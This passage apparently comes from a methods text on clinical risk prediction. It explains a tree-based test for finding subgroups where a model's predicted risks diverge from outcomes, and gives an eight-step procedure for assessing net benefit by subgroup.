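1. For each characteristic, such as age, it puts people in order and compares two running totals, the share of all outcomes so far and the share of all predicted risk so far. The largest gap between the two is the test statistic.
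2. It shuffles the outcomes and predictions among people 500 times to see how large a gap chance would produce, and corrects for the number of characteristics.
3. It splits the group on the characteristic with the strongest evidence, at the point where the discrepancy is largest, and repeats the process in each part, up to five levels deep.

In simulations, the tree produced false alarms at about the intended rate. In six models of death after a heart attack, it repeatedly found differences by age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure.

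The tree compares shares of a total, so it can't detect a model that doubles everybody's predicted risk. It therefore needs an ordinary calibration check alongside it. It can also flag a group whose predictions are wrong only at risks far from the threshold, where the errors don't change any decisions. A group it finds is therefore a candidate for a net benefit analysis in new data.

### A subgroup analysis step by step

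1. **Name the decision.** Write down what the doctor will do for people above the cut-off, what happens to them now, and whether there is enough treatment for everyone selected.
2. **Set the threshold.** Derive a range from the benefits and harms of treatment before looking at any results, and ask whether they differ between groups.
3. **Choose a few groups in advance.** Ask clinicians and patients who might be harmed, and label any group found later as exploratory.
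4. **Check the data in each group.** Find out who is missing, who was already on treatment and how often doctors miss the outcome, then calculate how large an error would reverse the result.
5. **Calculate net benefit per group.** Compare the model with treating everyone, treating no one and current practice, and give the number of people and cases behind each figure.
6. **Look for a remedy where the model loses.** Check calibration near the threshold, recalibrate on separate data if necessary, and otherwise consider another policy for that group.
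7. **Convert to health outcomes.** Use each group's own treatment effect. If some groups gain and others lose, the K-value shows how different the value of a true positive would have to be to reverse the total.
8. **Report the uncertainty.** Give an interval for each difference between policies, the probability that the chosen policy is best, and the value of more data where that probability is low. Include the groups in which the result was unfavourable or unclear.
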